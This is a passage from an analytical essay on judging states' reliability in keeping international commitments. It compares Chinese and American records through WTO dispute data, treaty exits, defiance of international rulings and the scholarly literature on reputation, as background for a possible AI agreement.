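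But the calculation assumes that the observer looked at one test. If the state faced ten comparable tests and kept its word in the other nine, each of those nine has a ratio of 0.98 / 0.7 = 1.4, and together they multiply the odds by about 21. With the breach included, the overall ratio is about 1.4, so the observer should end up at 58%, slightly more confident than before. Two people who agree that a breach was grave can reach opposite conclusions if only one of them counts the nine other tests.

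The supporter has to show that those nine tests were comparable. The tests also count for much less if nobody could have detected a breach, as with the Soviet laboratories. But the sceptic can't reasonably ignore hard promises that the state kept just because one case was grave.

### Choosing the rule before the cases

The remedy is to decide which cases count before looking at how they turned out. Medical researchers similarly began registering the main outcome of a drug trial in advance, so that they could no longer pick the most flattering result afterwards. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) compared large trials of heart treatments funded by one American institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, when such registration became standard, 17 reported a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Other changes over those years may have contributed to this large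 drop.

For China, a rule for choosing examples might cover every written commitment with a deadline or a measurable target that Beijing and Washington announced at leaders' meetings between 2015 and 2025. The researcher would grade each one as kept, partly kept, broken or uncertain, and would report how hard it was to keep and how easy a breach would have been to detect. The same rule has to apply to American promises, such as Washington's agreement at Busan to lower its fentanyl tariffs and to suspend for a year a regulation extending export controls to the affiliates of blacklisted companies.

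Setting the rule for choosing cases in advance works less well for history than for drug trials, because everyone already knows roughly how the famous cases ended. Starting the period in 2015, for example, brings in China's pledge that year on commercial hacking, and a sceptic or a supporter might choose the date for that reason. It helps to have both sides agree on the rule, and to report the results under several reasonable rules so that readers can see whether China looks reliable under one and unreliable under another.

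Observers can decide how to judge a new promise before they know whether it has been kept. At the Beijing summit in May 2026, China promised to buy American aircraft and farm products. By September, Harding saw growing evidence that China was not keeping its commitments, since the Boeing deal was reportedly falling apart and soybean purchases had picked up only in the previous couple of weeks. But American farmers harvest soybeans in the autumn, when Chinese buying normally rises, so slow summer purchases could be a bad sign or normal for the season. A schedule of expected purchases, published in May, would have let observers tell which.

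## Comparing the records of rival states

Selecting Chinese and American promises by the same rule would remove one source of bias, but it would not make the two records comparable. China and the United States have accepted different obligations, and different organisations monitor their compliance with different degrees of access. The two governments also tend to escape inconvenient commitments in different ways. It is therefore hard to test which country breaks more promises.

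The best data come from the WTO, whose members have brought more than 600 disputes since 1995. *The effectiveness of the WTO dispute settlement system* (Reich, 2017) describes the procedure. A government that thinks another member is breaking the rules first asks for consultations. If these fail, it can request a panel, whose ruling becomes binding unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. The loser gets a reasonable time to comply. If it fails to do so, the winner can ask a second panel to confirm this and can request permission to retaliate with trade sanctions. An analyst can measure compliance at each stage, and the ranking of the two countries depends on which stage the analyst picks.

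### Counting complaints

By October 2021, other WTO members had filed 156 complaints against the United States and 47 against China, according to Zhou's *The Impact of the WTO Dispute Settlement System on China*. Since then, China, Canada and Brazil have filed at least nine more against the United States, and the European Union and Canada have filed at least six more against China. This brings the totals for late 2026 to at least 165 against the United States and at least 53 against China. In one of the newest cases, Brazil complained in July 2026 about additional American duties of 25% and 12.5% on its goods, according to Xinhua's *Brazil initiates WTO dispute consultations over additional duties imposed by U.S* (2026). Brazil asked for a panel in November, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

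Judged by the number of complaints against each country, the American record looks about three times as bad as China's. *Infographic* (2018), from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, treated this difference as a sign that Washington does not fulfil its commitments.

But a complaint is only an accusation, and several countries often make the same one. The 47 complaints against China concerned 34 separate matters. Most accusations that reach a ruling succeed. Up to March 2020, panels or appeal judges had found at least one violation in 72 of 84 rulings in cases against the United States, or 86%. International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *U.S. "Wins" and "Losses" in WTO Disputes* (2020) puts this close to the average for accused members. China had lost 16 of 18 completed cases outright by late 2016, according to *The WTO in Wonderland* (2016) from the Washington think tank CSIS. These similar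 percentages are a poor measure of how often either country breaks the rules, because governments mostly litigate cases they expect to win.

#### Allowing for trade

A country that trades more has more chances to break trade rules, so CSIS divided each member's share of complaints by its share of world trade. A ratio of 1 means that a member faced complaints in proportion to its trade. From 1995 to 2016, the United States faced 24.9% of complaints with 11.7% of trade, a ratio of 2.1. China faced 7.2% with 8.1% of trade, a ratio of 0.9. The European Union, with over a third of world trade, had a ratio of about 0.5.

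China's figure is low in good part because of the dates chosen. China joined the WTO only in December 2001, and other members were lenient at first, bringing two complaints against it in five years. From 2006 to 2010 it accounted for 8.2% of trade but faced almost 24% of complaints, a ratio of 2.9. From 2011 to 2016 the ratio was about 1.8, and CSIS judged the recent Chinese and American records to be roughly equal and neither very good.

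Some governments may also be afraid to complain about China. The United States and the European Union brought over 70% of the WTO complaints against it, while a much wider range of countries brought complaints against those two. CSIS's *How Influential is China in the World Trade Organization?* suggests that China's opaque policymaking makes evidence harder to gather and that smaller members fear losing access to its market. It reports that South Korea and Taiwan, which depend heavily on trade with China, had filed no complaint against it by the end of 2019. Seoul objected in 2017 that China was punishing its companies because South Korea had accepted an American missile defence system, but it never made a formal complaint. In 2020, China reportedly restricted imports of Australian coal by informally instructing state-owned buyers. Zhou points out that such a measure is hard to challenge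 because no published decision exists. A Chinese breach is probably less likely to be detected than an American one, though nobody has measured the difference.

### Who obeys the rulings?

Reich tried to measure compliance by counting requests for permission to retaliate, assuming that a complainant who wins but sees no compliance will eventually make one. Members made 38 requests between 1995 and 2015. Of these, 26 were against the United States, six against the European Union and none against China. Of the complainants who won against the United States, 35% asked to retaliate, compared with about 20% of winners overall.

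The absence of retaliation requests against China is impressive, but it comes from only a dozen panel reports. Suppose China lost all twelve cases, each to a single complainant, and each winner had a 35% chance of having to ask for retaliation, the American rate. The chance of no requests would be 0.65¹², or about 0.6%. At the average rate of 20%, it would be 0.8¹², or about 7%. So Reich's data are good evidence that China obeyed rulings more readily than the United States did, and weaker evidence that it obeyed them more readily than the typical member.

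The American total needs some adjustment too. Eight of the 26 requests concerned a single law, the Byrd Amendment, which gave the proceeds of anti-dumping duties to the American companies that had asked for the duties. China's perfect score ended in July 2020, when the United States asked for permission to retaliate against it over support for grain farmers. The United States asked again in July 2021 over grain import quotas. In both cases, China maintained that it had complied.

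Bacchus, Lester and Zhu (2018), in *Disciplining China's Trade Practices at the WTO*, looked at what China did after each complaint. Of 27 matters, 22 were complete, and in all but one of these China took some step towards opening its market. They found no case in which China had simply ignored a ruling. By contrast, the United States had not complied with a ruling against its cotton subsidies (it paid Brazil $300 million in 2014 to settle the dispute), and the European Union still barred hormone-treated beef. The three worked for the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, and were trying to persuade the Trump administration to use the WTO instead of tariffs. Their finding supports that argument, but they published the list of cases, so sceptics can check the finding.

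But "some step" is a low standard, and Bacchus and colleagues acknowledge complaints about "paper compliance". In 2012 a panel ruled that China was illegally protecting UnionPay, its domestic card network. China changed its rules, but according to CSIS its central bank did not let Mastercard and American Express set up card operations until early 2020. This would count as compliance in a table of rulings obeyed, even though foreign companies saw little benefit for almost eight years.

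#### Breaches that end in time

Zhou calls China's record of carrying out WTO rulings "impressive", but also shows how a state can obey every ruling and still benefit from breaking the rules. WTO remedies apply only to the future, so a government that stops breaking a rule when it loses a case faces no penalty for the years before.

China used to charge 25% on imported car parts that together made up a complete vehicle, instead of the usual 10% (Lester and Zhu, 2018, *China's Response to WTO Complaints Filed Against It*). It repealed the charge in 2009, after a dispute of about three and a half years. By then, its car industry was the second-largest in the world by output. Zhou calls such cases temporary breaches. In repeated breaches, a government loses a case and then does something very similar. China removed illegal export limits on rare earths in 2015, and a year later the United States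 and the European Union were challenging its export limits on other raw materials. China soon removed those as well.

A count of obeyed rulings leaves out how many rules a state breaks and for how long. For example, State A breaks ten rules for four years each and stops whenever it loses a case. State B breaks two rules, stops one breach after four years and continues the other for twenty. A has obeyed 100% of rulings and B only 50%, but A has spent a combined 40 years in breach, against 24 for B.

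Zhou argues that these tactics are open to every member and that the United States and the European Union have used them more. For years the United States kept using "zeroing", a way of calculating anti-dumping duties that ignores a foreign company's high-priced sales, despite repeated rulings against it. Zhou also thinks China already wanted many of the changes it made after losing cases, such as ending tax rebates for chipmakers, so those cases were a fairly easy test of its compliance. The film case was a harder test because state companies resisted giving up their control over imports. It was China's only major failure to comply in the completed cases, and China gave American films more access to its market as compensation.

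### Different promises

China's obligations in the WTO are unusually deep. It negotiated for 15 years to join. Among countries that joined after 1995, only Russia accepted more extensive commitments, according to CSIS. China promised to let markets set prices and to stop interfering in the commercial decisions of state-owned companies. It also submitted to a special review of its compliance during its first decade, which no other member has had to do.

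Some of these obligations apply to China but not to most members. WTO rules generally allow governments to tax exports, but China promised to abolish nearly all such taxes. When it kept them on raw materials and rare earths, the WTO's judges held that it could not invoke the usual exceptions for conserving scarce resources. Most other members could have lawfully imposed the same taxes. A fair count would therefore list breaches of these special obligations separately and give China more credit for meeting them than for meeting ordinary ones.

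One of the special terms may have led to American and European breaches that no count includes. China agreed to let other members treat it as a non-market economy for 15 years, which made it easier for them to impose anti-dumping duties on its goods. The United States and the European Union continued to do so after the 15 years ended in December 2016, arguing that the expiry only shifted the burden of proof. China brought cases against both but let them lapse without a ruling. Zhou, who studied the negotiating record, thinks the parties had clearly agreed that the treatment would end. CSIS infers that China let the cases lapse because it expected to lose.

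#### The charge of breaking the wider rules

The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) reports to Congress every year on China's compliance with all its WTO obligations, whether or not anyone has brought a case. The latest edition, the *2025 Report to Congress on China’s WTO Compliance* (2026), covers subjects from industrial plans to potatoes. It discusses China's adoption of market principles and its compliance with WTO rules under separate headings, though public debate often fails to distinguish the two.

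In an earlier edition of its report, USTR called China's compliance record "poor" but attributed the "vast majority of the harm" to China's state-led economy and not to "periodic non-compliance" with the rules, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *China, Not U.S., Is Pursuing Trade Decoupling, USTR Says*. When releasing another edition, USTR (2025) objected that China's approach "runs counter to the norms and principles" of the WTO. The Star's *US criticises China's WTO compliance as industry groups mount complaints* (2026) reports that a senior American trade official accused Beijing in October 2026 of targeting entire industries for global dominance. Much of this conduct doesn't break WTO rules, so it bears more on whether those rules are adequate than on China's compliance record, even if the criticisms are true and the conduct does great damage to other countries.

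China answered the American report of February 2024 by accusing Washington of breaking WTO rules itself, according to Prensa Latina's *China rejects US report and reiterates commitment to WTO* (2024). Copying the American method, its commerce ministry, MOFCOM (2025), says it has published an annual report on American compliance since 2023, and accuses Washington of "severe violations" through the "reciprocal tariffs" of 2025. The accusation has substance, because those tariffs exceeded the ceilings that the United States had accepted in the WTO. Washington defended them by invoking a national security exception that it says no panel may review. A lost case is decent evidence that a breach took place, even if the government then ended it. A Chinese business group therefore goes too far when it argues, according to Inside U.S. Trade's *Chinese business rep*, that lost cases are "irrelevant"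 as evidence of non-compliance.

Each government examines only the other. Reading both reports side by side gives two prosecutions and no comparison.

### After the appeals body stopped working

Measures based on rulings became much less useful in December 2019, when the Appellate Body, the WTO's court of appeal, was left with one of the three judges needed to hear an appeal. The United States had been blocking appointments because it thought the judges had exceeded their powers and missed their deadlines. In September 2026 it blocked the selection process for the hundredth time, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*.

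The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019, so a government that loses before a panel can keep the ruling from becoming binding by appealing it. The United States did this in 2020, after a panel had ruled against its tariffs on Chinese goods. China did the same in 2021, after losing a case it had brought against American duties on solar panels. Counts of disobeyed rulings will be lower after 2019 because governments that would once have disobeyed a ruling can now stop it from taking effect.

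The change also affects the two countries unequally. China has joined a temporary appeals arrangement with the European Union and other members, so its disputes with them can still end in a binding ruling. The United States has not joined. When a panel ruled in January 2026 that American clean energy subsidies broke WTO rules, China's commerce ministry welcomed the decision (MOFCOM, 2026), but the United States could still appeal to stop it from becoming binding.

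| Measure | China | United States | Whose record looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints received by October 2021 | 47 | 156 | China's |
| Complaints received by November 2026 (minimum) | 53 | 165 | China's |
| Share of complaints divided by share of trade, 1995–2016 | 0.9 | 2.1 | China's |
| Same ratio, 2011–2016 | 1.8 | Similar, according to CSIS | Neither |
| Requests to retaliate, 1995–2015 | 0 | 26 | China's |
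| Compliance with the wider rules | "Poor", according to USTR | "Severe violations", according to MOFCOM | Depends on the judge |

China does better than the United States on most of the rows that contain numbers, but those rows miss informal measures, complaints that smaller countries were afraid to bring, and breaches that ended just in time to go uncounted. An analyst who thinks these are common in China's case can accept every number in the table and still rank China below the United States.

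### Leaving, and never joining

A state cannot break a treaty it never joined or has lawfully left. It can therefore have a clean compliance record and still be of little use to a country that wants lasting restraint.

China and the United States have signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty but not ratified it. The US Senate voted it down in 1999, and China's legislature has never approved it. Because the treaty is not in force, a strict count of treaty violations would omit the alleged Chinese test of June 2020 even if it took place. Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 and revoked its ratification in 2023, which was a kind of exit. A partner that wants a permanent end to testing does not have such a ban in force with any of the three.

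A state can also look worse than its rival for having ratified a treaty that the rival did not. In July 2026 the United States imposed a 12.5% tariff on Chinese goods, citing forced labour. China replied that the United States had never ratified the Forced Labour Convention of 1930, as Global Times' *China opposes US tariffs under 'forced labor' pretext* (2026) reports. China ratified it only in 2022. Since then, critics have been able to describe coerced work in Xinjiang as a breach of the treaty, while no one can accuse the United States of breaching it. The same is true of the Law of the Sea Convention, which China joined in 1996 and the United States has never joined, although it accepts most of the convention's rules as customary law. The positions are reversed for the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, which the United States ratified in 1992 and China signed in 1998 but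 has not ratified.

The United States has withdrawn from many more prominent commitments than China this century. It left the ABM Treaty in 2002, the INF Treaty in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed surveillance flights, in 2020. It has left the Paris climate agreement twice, most recently in January 2026. Its withdrawal from the World Health Organization took effect that same month, and President Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 more international bodies and agreements, including the UN's framework convention on climate change. In 2018 Trump also abandoned the nuclear deal with Iran, which American officials had treated as a political commitment.

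These exits differ as evidence of a state's reliability. The United States left the INF Treaty after accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden missile, and its NATO allies supported the accusation. But when Trump abandoned the Iran nuclear deal, international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits.

China has seldom withdrawn from major treaties. More often it has stayed in them and disputed what they require, as it did over Hong Kong, or excluded awkward subjects in advance. In 2006, for example, it used a clause in the Law of the Sea Convention to exempt disputes over sea boundaries and military activities from compulsory arbitration.

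A state with a better compliance record can still be less likely to maintain a restraint, because a restraint can end through exit as well as breach. Suppose that each year State A has a 1% chance of breaching an agreement and an 8% chance of leaving it, while State B has a 5% chance of breaching it and never leaves. After ten years, A has only about a 7% chance of having committed a breach, compared with about 40% for B. But the agreement with A has only about a 39% chance (0.91¹⁰) of still holding, compared with about 60% (0.95¹⁰) for the agreement with B.

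A state that withdraws from treaties openly can be a better partner than one that breaches them secretly. Withdrawal usually comes with notice, six months in the case of the ABM Treaty, which gives the other side time to prepare, while a secret breach gives no warning. A partner that could recover its position within six months should prefer the state that withdraws openly. The warning would be much less useful to a partner that could not reverse its own restraint because it had dismantled a factory or published a secret. The length of the notice period and the speed at which each side can resume the restricted activity therefore matter as much as either state's record.

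### Three great powers and three rulings

Another way to compare rivals is to look at how they responded to similar tests. Critics of China often cite its rejection of the 2016 ruling on the South China Sea, and its defenders reply that other great powers do the same. The usual comparisons are the American response to the Nicaragua judgment of 1986 and the Russian response to the *Arctic Sunrise* rulings.

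Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1984 for mining its harbours and arming the Contra rebels. The United States argued that the court had no jurisdiction, lost on that point, and withdrew from the case in January 1985. Later that year it gave notice that it was ending its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction. In June 1986 the court held that the United States had broken international law and owed compensation. The United States rejected the judgment and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance, and Congress approved another $100 million for the Contras. Military aid ended in 1988, mainly because Congress had turned against the policy. Nicaragua dropped its claim in 1991, after voters had replaced the government that brought it, and the United States never paid.

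In September 2013 Russian forces seized the *Arctic Sunrise*, a Dutch-flagged Greenpeace ship, and detained the 30 people on it after activists had tried to board an oil platform. An international tribunal ordered Russia to release the ship and the detainees in return for a bond. Russia refused to take part in the proceedings, but it freed the detainees within weeks under an amnesty and returned the ship the next year, presenting both as decisions under Russian law. A second tribunal held in 2015 that the seizure was illegal and later awarded the Netherlands about €5.4 million. Russia at first refused to pay, then settled in 2019 for €2.7 million.

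The Philippines brought its case against China in 2013. China also refused to take part, arguing that the dispute was really about sovereignty and boundaries, which lay outside the tribunal's power. In July 2016 the tribunal rejected that argument. It held that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources across most of the South China Sea, and that China had unlawfully kept Filipino fishermen away from Scarborough Shoal. China called the ruling "null and void". Some Filipino fishermen returned to the shoal a few months later, when a new Philippine president sought better relations, but Chinese coast guard ships stayed and have since used water cannon against Philippine vessels. In September 2025 China declared a nature reserve at the shoal.

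All three governments denied that the tribunal had jurisdiction, and all three refused to take part in at least some of the proceedings. None openly carried out the ruling when it came. Russia eventually did the most of what the tribunals had asked. But it would be a mistake to conclude that Russia respects international law most, because the cases differ in several ways that the matching does not control for:

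- Releasing a protest ship and paying a few million euros costs much less than giving up a claim to a sea or a proxy war.
- The Dutch government kept pressing its claim, while later governments in Nicaragua and the Philippines put theirs aside, in Manila's case only for a time.
- The American dispute ended after five years. The Chinese one has lasted a decade and could still change.
- Congress could cut off the Contras against the president's wishes. China has no comparable institution.

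All three cases are also famous because a great power defied a court, so they cannot show how often great powers do so. The United States and Canada agreed to ask the court to divide the Gulf of Maine between their fishermen, and the United States accepted the 1984 judgment. China has never submitted a territorial dispute to an international court, so it has no equivalent case.

Comparing China's record with America's does weaken the inference from defiance to unreliability. If great powers usually defy rulings that touch their security, defiance does little to separate reliable ones from unreliable ones. Suppose that a reliable great power would defy such a ruling 80% of the time and an unreliable one 95% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 0.84, and an observer who began at even odds would lower the probability that the state is reliable only from 50% to 46%. But even a perfect match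 with American conduct wouldn't make China reliable. A country deciding whether to rely on Beijing needs to know what Beijing will do, and it is no safer because Washington once behaved just as badly.

### Who judges

Much of the evidence in these comparisons comes from governments writing about their rivals. The most influential example in arms control is the compliance report that the US State Department sends to Congress each year. American law requires the report to assess the United States as well as other countries, and to list any substantive questions that others have raised about American conduct.

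The report covers both legal duties and political commitments, and it uses three grades of wording. The strongest is a finding that a country is in "violation", which recent editions have applied to the Russian and North Korean germ weapons programmes. The next is a statement that Washington "cannot certify" compliance, as with China's obligations on chemical weapons. The mildest is "concerns", such as those about Chinese research on toxins and, until the public accusation of 2026, about activity at Lop Nur. Quoting all three as "violations" would present suspicions as breaches.

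Recent editions of the State Department's compliance report have found that the United States fully complied with all its obligations. That could be correct, since government lawyers review American weapons programmes in advance to keep them within the treaties. But the same government ran the programmes, interpreted the treaties and judged whether it had complied. It also applies a different test to its rivals. It can record a "concern" about a Chinese laboratory because it lacks information, but when Russia objected that American missile defence launchers in Romania could fire cruise missiles banned by the INF Treaty, it rebutted the claim. Washington may have been right on both points, but readers can't easily tell because the public version leaves out most of the intelligence.

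American officials have criticised the report too. In April 2019 the State Department published a shortened edition, took it down and then restored it. Officials told Reuters they feared that it slanted its account of Iran for political purposes, and senior Democrats in Congress demanded an explanation. A change in wording from one year to the next may therefore reflect a change of officials as well as a change in foreign conduct. The episode doesn't discredit the report's findings on other countries, and American accusations have sometimes been right when outside experts doubted them, as with Soviet germ weapons.

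Independent bodies can correct such judgments, particularly when they have their own access to evidence. In March 2003, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the Security Council that documents supposedly showing Iraqi purchases of uranium from Niger were not authentic. The American government had relied on that story, but the agency, which had technical staff and no wish for war, quickly exposed the forgery.

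The independence of inspectors and UN experts has limits. Inspectors can go only where a treaty lets them, and the Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors. Governments also often control what happens to a finding. In August 2022 the UN's human rights office reported that China's treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang might amount to crimes against humanity. Two months later the UN Human Rights Council, which consists of governments, voted 19 to 17 against holding a debate on the report. The report is much better evidence about China's conduct than the vote, but a count of UN resolutions would include only the vote.

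### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison needs obligations that both states have accepted and a common measure, such as breaches per inspection or per year of membership. Observers must also be about equally likely to detect a breach by either state, and someone other than the two rivals should decide what counts as a breach. The Chemical Weapons Convention comes closer to meeting these conditions than most treaties. China and the United States have both belonged since it took effect in 1997, and the same international inspectors visit declared sites in both countries.

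The Chemical Weapons Convention required members to destroy their chemical weapons. The United States had declared almost 28,000 tonnes and China had declared none. The final deadline was April 2012, but the United States did not finish until July 2023. The other members had voted in 2011 to let it continue under closer reporting, without ruling on whether missing the deadline was a breach. Counting missed deadlines would therefore make the United States look less reliable than China, which by its own declaration had no weapons to destroy.

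Analysts could compare the United States and China on duties both had under the Chemical Weapons Convention, such as filing annual declarations on time and giving inspectors prompt access to chemical plants. They could not compare them on hidden weapons, because routine inspections cover only declared sites. The convention allows a member to demand a surprise inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but no member has ever done so. The United States has instead published its doubts about China in its own annual report, where no neutral inspector can test them.

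## Whether conduct in one field predicts conduct in another

If inspectors confirmed that China had met all its duties under the Chemical Weapons Convention, people would still disagree about what this meant for an agreement on AI. Those who think some states are honest and others dishonest would see it as evidence that China will keep whatever else it signs, but it would tell them little beyond chemical weapons if they thought a state's conduct depends mainly on how burdensome each agreement is.

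### One reputation or several

Downs and Jones (2002) argue in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* that a state that breaks an agreement usually damages its reputation much less widely than many scholars of international law have held. Those scholars have reasoned that states keep even inconvenient agreements because a breach would make other governments wary of them in every field.

Downs and Jones begin with two facts that are hard to explain if, as is usually assumed, every breach hurts a state's reputation everywhere. Breaches should then be very rare, but states often comply much less than this would predict. The same state also often keeps some agreements much better than others. When Downs and Jones were writing, the United States was behind on its UN dues but had paid its NATO bills. Officials at each organisation planned around the record that affected them, rather than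 an average of the two.

Their explanation runs as follows.

1. The cost of keeping an agreement rises and falls. A recession, for instance, makes it more painful to keep tariffs low but may barely affect a treaty on pesticides.
2. A state keeps an agreement while the benefits exceed the costs. A very valuable agreement can therefore survive a rise in costs that would end a marginal one.
3. A breach shows that the costs of one agreement have risen above its value to that state.
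4. This is evidence about another agreement only if similar pressures affect its costs, and if the state values it no more than the one it broke.
5. Other governments notice where a state is reliable and where it isn't, and they would make poor decisions if they ignored the difference. The state therefore has several reputations, whether it wants them or not.

An invented example illustrates the two conditions in step 4. Suppose that the burden of complying with an agreement in any year is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and that a state breaks the agreement when the burden exceeds the agreement's value. It will break an agreement worth 60 in 40% of years and one worth 90 in 10% of years. If the same pressures make the two burdens equal each year, a state that breaks the agreement worth 90 is certain to break the one worth 60, but a state that breaks the one worth 60 has only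 a 25% chance (10/40) of breaking the one worth 90. If the two burdens are unrelated, breaking one agreement doesn't change the chance of breaking the other.

Downs and Jones treat the value a state places on a commitment as something close to a cut-off. When a small Haitian force turned away American troops at Port-au-Prince in 1993, an American policymaker lamented the damage to American credibility. Downs and Jones reply that German officials did not start to doubt the American promise to defend Germany, because they knew that Washington valued it far more than its commitment in Haiti. That seems right for Haiti and Germany. But in the example, a breach of the lesser agreement still raised the chance of breaking the greater one from 10% to 25%, so the effect of value is better understood as a matter of degree.

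They also reject the idea that a state has a fixed character, because such a state should be about equally reliable under all its agreements. But a government that lies easily could still lie more often where the temptation is greater, so uneven compliance shows only that character is not the sole influence. Their paper is also mainly theoretical. They suggest that trade and security agreements are the most closely connected with other fields, since recessions and wars affect so much else, and that breaches of environmental and human rights agreements have narrower implications. But they admit that little is known about how closely the burdens of different agreements rise and fall together.

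Governments sometimes retaliate in one field for misconduct in another. The United States, for example, periodically threatened to oppose China's entry into the WTO because of China's human rights record. Downs and Jones interpret this as attempted coercion. A government trying to coerce an offender picks the field where retaliation hurts most, whereas one that expected the offender to cheat in other fields would protect itself where it was most exposed. The threats therefore don't show that Washington thought a state that jails dissidents was more likely to cheat on tariffs.

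A breach damages trust in more fields when a state or its regime is new, because others have little other evidence about it. Downs and Jones compare this with hiring a teenager to build a website, which he botches. Someone who has just met him might also decide not to trust him with the house keys, while a neighbour who has known him for years would conclude only that he can't program. Most governments have dealt with China for a long time, but AI is a new field, so they have to use evidence from other fields and decide which ones are similar enough to AI.

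### Do governments judge one another by past conduct?

Other scholars have questioned whether past conduct shapes expectations much. Most of them study resolve, a state's willingness to risk war to get what it wants.

*Reputation and International Politics* (Mercer 1996) examined three crises before the First World War, two over Morocco and one over Bosnia. Mercer argued that leaders explain a rival's retreat by its circumstances and its firmness by its character. A state can therefore gain a reputation for toughness among its enemies, but is unlikely to gain one for weakness. Mercer added the example of Korea in a 2013 article, which *America's Reputation Isn't On The Line* (Appel 2013) quotes at length. When North Korea invaded the South in 1950, the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, was sure that his country's credibility was at stake. Mercer thinks such worries were often mistaken.

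Daryl Press reached a similar conclusion in *What causes credibility?* (2001), which used government archives to study how American and British officials judged Soviet threats during the crises over Berlin and Cuba from 1958 to 1962. Moscow repeatedly made threats and backed down, yet officials took its threats more seriously over time. Press argues that they looked at Soviet power and the interests at stake, not at what Moscow had done before. *The Credibility of Power* (Press, 2004) found the same among German leaders in the 1930s, who believed British and French threats when the military balance favoured the Allies and dismissed them when it shifted.

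Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, object that these studies could miss the effect of past conduct, because it may already have shaped a leader's view of a rival's interests before the crisis began, so nobody needs to mention it during the crisis. They therefore examined how often disputes start, using data on 2,332 militarised incidents from 1816 to 2001. For each year and each pair of countries, they recorded whether one challenged the other and whether the target had recently backed down without using force. They gave a retreat full weight in the following year, then reduced that weight to zero over a decade. They also controlled for power, alliances, distance, democracy and the number of disputes the target had recently been in.

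| Target's recent history | Chance of a new challenge |
|---|---|
| Backed down last year | More than twice that of a country with no retreat in ten years |
| Same, counting only challengers not involved in the earlier retreat | About 60% higher |
| Backed down over territory last year | More than 15 times as high for a new dispute over territory |
| Backed down over something else | Much smaller effect on disputes over territory, not statistically significant |
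| No victory by force in ten years | 50% higher than for a country that won last year |

A country might back down because of a weakness that the controls miss, and challengers might be responding to that weakness rather than to the retreat itself. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo partly address this by comparing the same pair of countries at different times, and the effect remains. A critic replying to them in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, doubted that their tests measure what they are meant to measure. The critic also pointed out that Saddam Hussein believed the United States would carry out its threats and resisted anyway, so a reputation for resolve may not achieve much even where it exists.

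The figures on territory fit Downs and Jones's argument fairly well. Governments seem to learn from a state's past conduct, but they apply what they learn mostly to similar disputes.

Governments can draw the wrong lesson from another state's record, even when that record seems to cover the same field. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister reasoned that Britain had always bargained over its former empire instead of fighting, from Suez in 1956 to Rhodesia. But Britain sent a fleet and retook the islands.

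Resolve is also different from keeping agreements, and the two can conflict. A state willing to risk war for its interests may be quicker to break a treaty that stands in its way. The review article *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security* (2020) finds growing agreement that reputation matters, but criticises the field for concentrating on reputation for resolve and neglecting other kinds. Some research does cover keeping agreements. Writing in War on the Rocks, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo cite findings that countries which honour their alliances attract more partners and get better terms than those which don't, and that reputation matters to lenders. But these findings concern what conduct in one alliance suggests about another, or one loan about another, so they don't show that a country which repays its debts will keep an arms treaty.

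### China's conduct in different fields

Johnston (2019), in *China in a World of Orders*, applies similar reasoning to China. Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist at Harvard, argues that there is no single "liberal international order" for Beijing to uphold or overthrow. Different norms and institutions govern arms, trade, human rights, the environment and information, and some of them contradict one another. A companion article, Johnston's *The Failures of the 'Failure of Engagement' with China* (2019), compares China's support for three of these orders:

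- Strong support for the "constitutive" order, which consists of sovereignty, territorial integrity and the United Nations.
- Moderate support for the trade order. China's tariffs fell a great deal after the 1990s, but it kept many other barriers. From 2014 to 2018 it lowered restrictions in 8 of 22 service sectors and raised them in 10, mostly by small amounts.
- The least support for the "political development" order, which protects civil and political liberties. China invokes sovereignty against it, using the norms of one order to oppose another.

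Johnston also takes six aims that President Clinton set out in 1997 for drawing China into international arrangements, and judges that China's support has grown in five, including arms control, counterterrorism and the environment, but not in human rights. China generally defends territorial integrity vigorously, but Johnston calls it an obvious outlier in the South China Sea, which suggests that even a single field can be too broad a category.

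These ratings are one scholar's judgement, in an article written to rebut the claim that American engagement with China had failed. They also measure support, not compliance, and China can praise an order while evading its rules. *China and the International Order* (Mazarr, Heath and Cevallos, 2018), a study for the Pentagon's internal think tank, finds that China supported the main norms on trade and on the spread of weapons but fell far short of complete compliance, and that some of its industrial policy seemed calculated to get around the spirit of the rules.

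The unevenness follows a pattern, however. Mazarr and colleagues observe that China, like the United States and other great powers, has demanded exceptions when it sees vital interests at stake. Johnston similarly rates China's support highest for rules that shield the Communist Party from outside interference and lowest for rules that would weaken the party's hold on power. To predict China's conduct in a new field, an analyst would therefore do better to ask how far an agreement threatens the party's control than to calculate China's average compliance across all fields. But observers noticed this pattern after the fact, and it needs testing on new cases.

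### When old evidence expires

Even evidence from the right field may be out of date, because a state's leaders, power and interests change. Mazarr and colleagues describe China as often hostile to the international system under Mao and more supportive of it from the late 1970s. It would have been a serious mistake to judge China in 1995 by its conduct in 1965, and its conduct in 1995 could also mislead someone judging it in 2026.

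Scholars disagree about how much a change of leader matters. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that a country that had backed down was about as likely to face new challenges whether or not the leader responsible was still in office. Danielle Lupton argues that leaders also build their own reputations, according to RJISSF's *Roundtable 14-12*, a scholarly discussion of her book. For China, the question matters a good deal when judging promises that Jiang Zemin or Hu Jintao made, but less than usual when the evidence is recent, because Xi Jinping has led the country since late 2012.

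Growing power can make a state less reliable because others can do less to it, but it can also give the state more to lose from disorder. A state's interests can also change without any change in its power, as when Hong Kong's economy became less important to Beijing.

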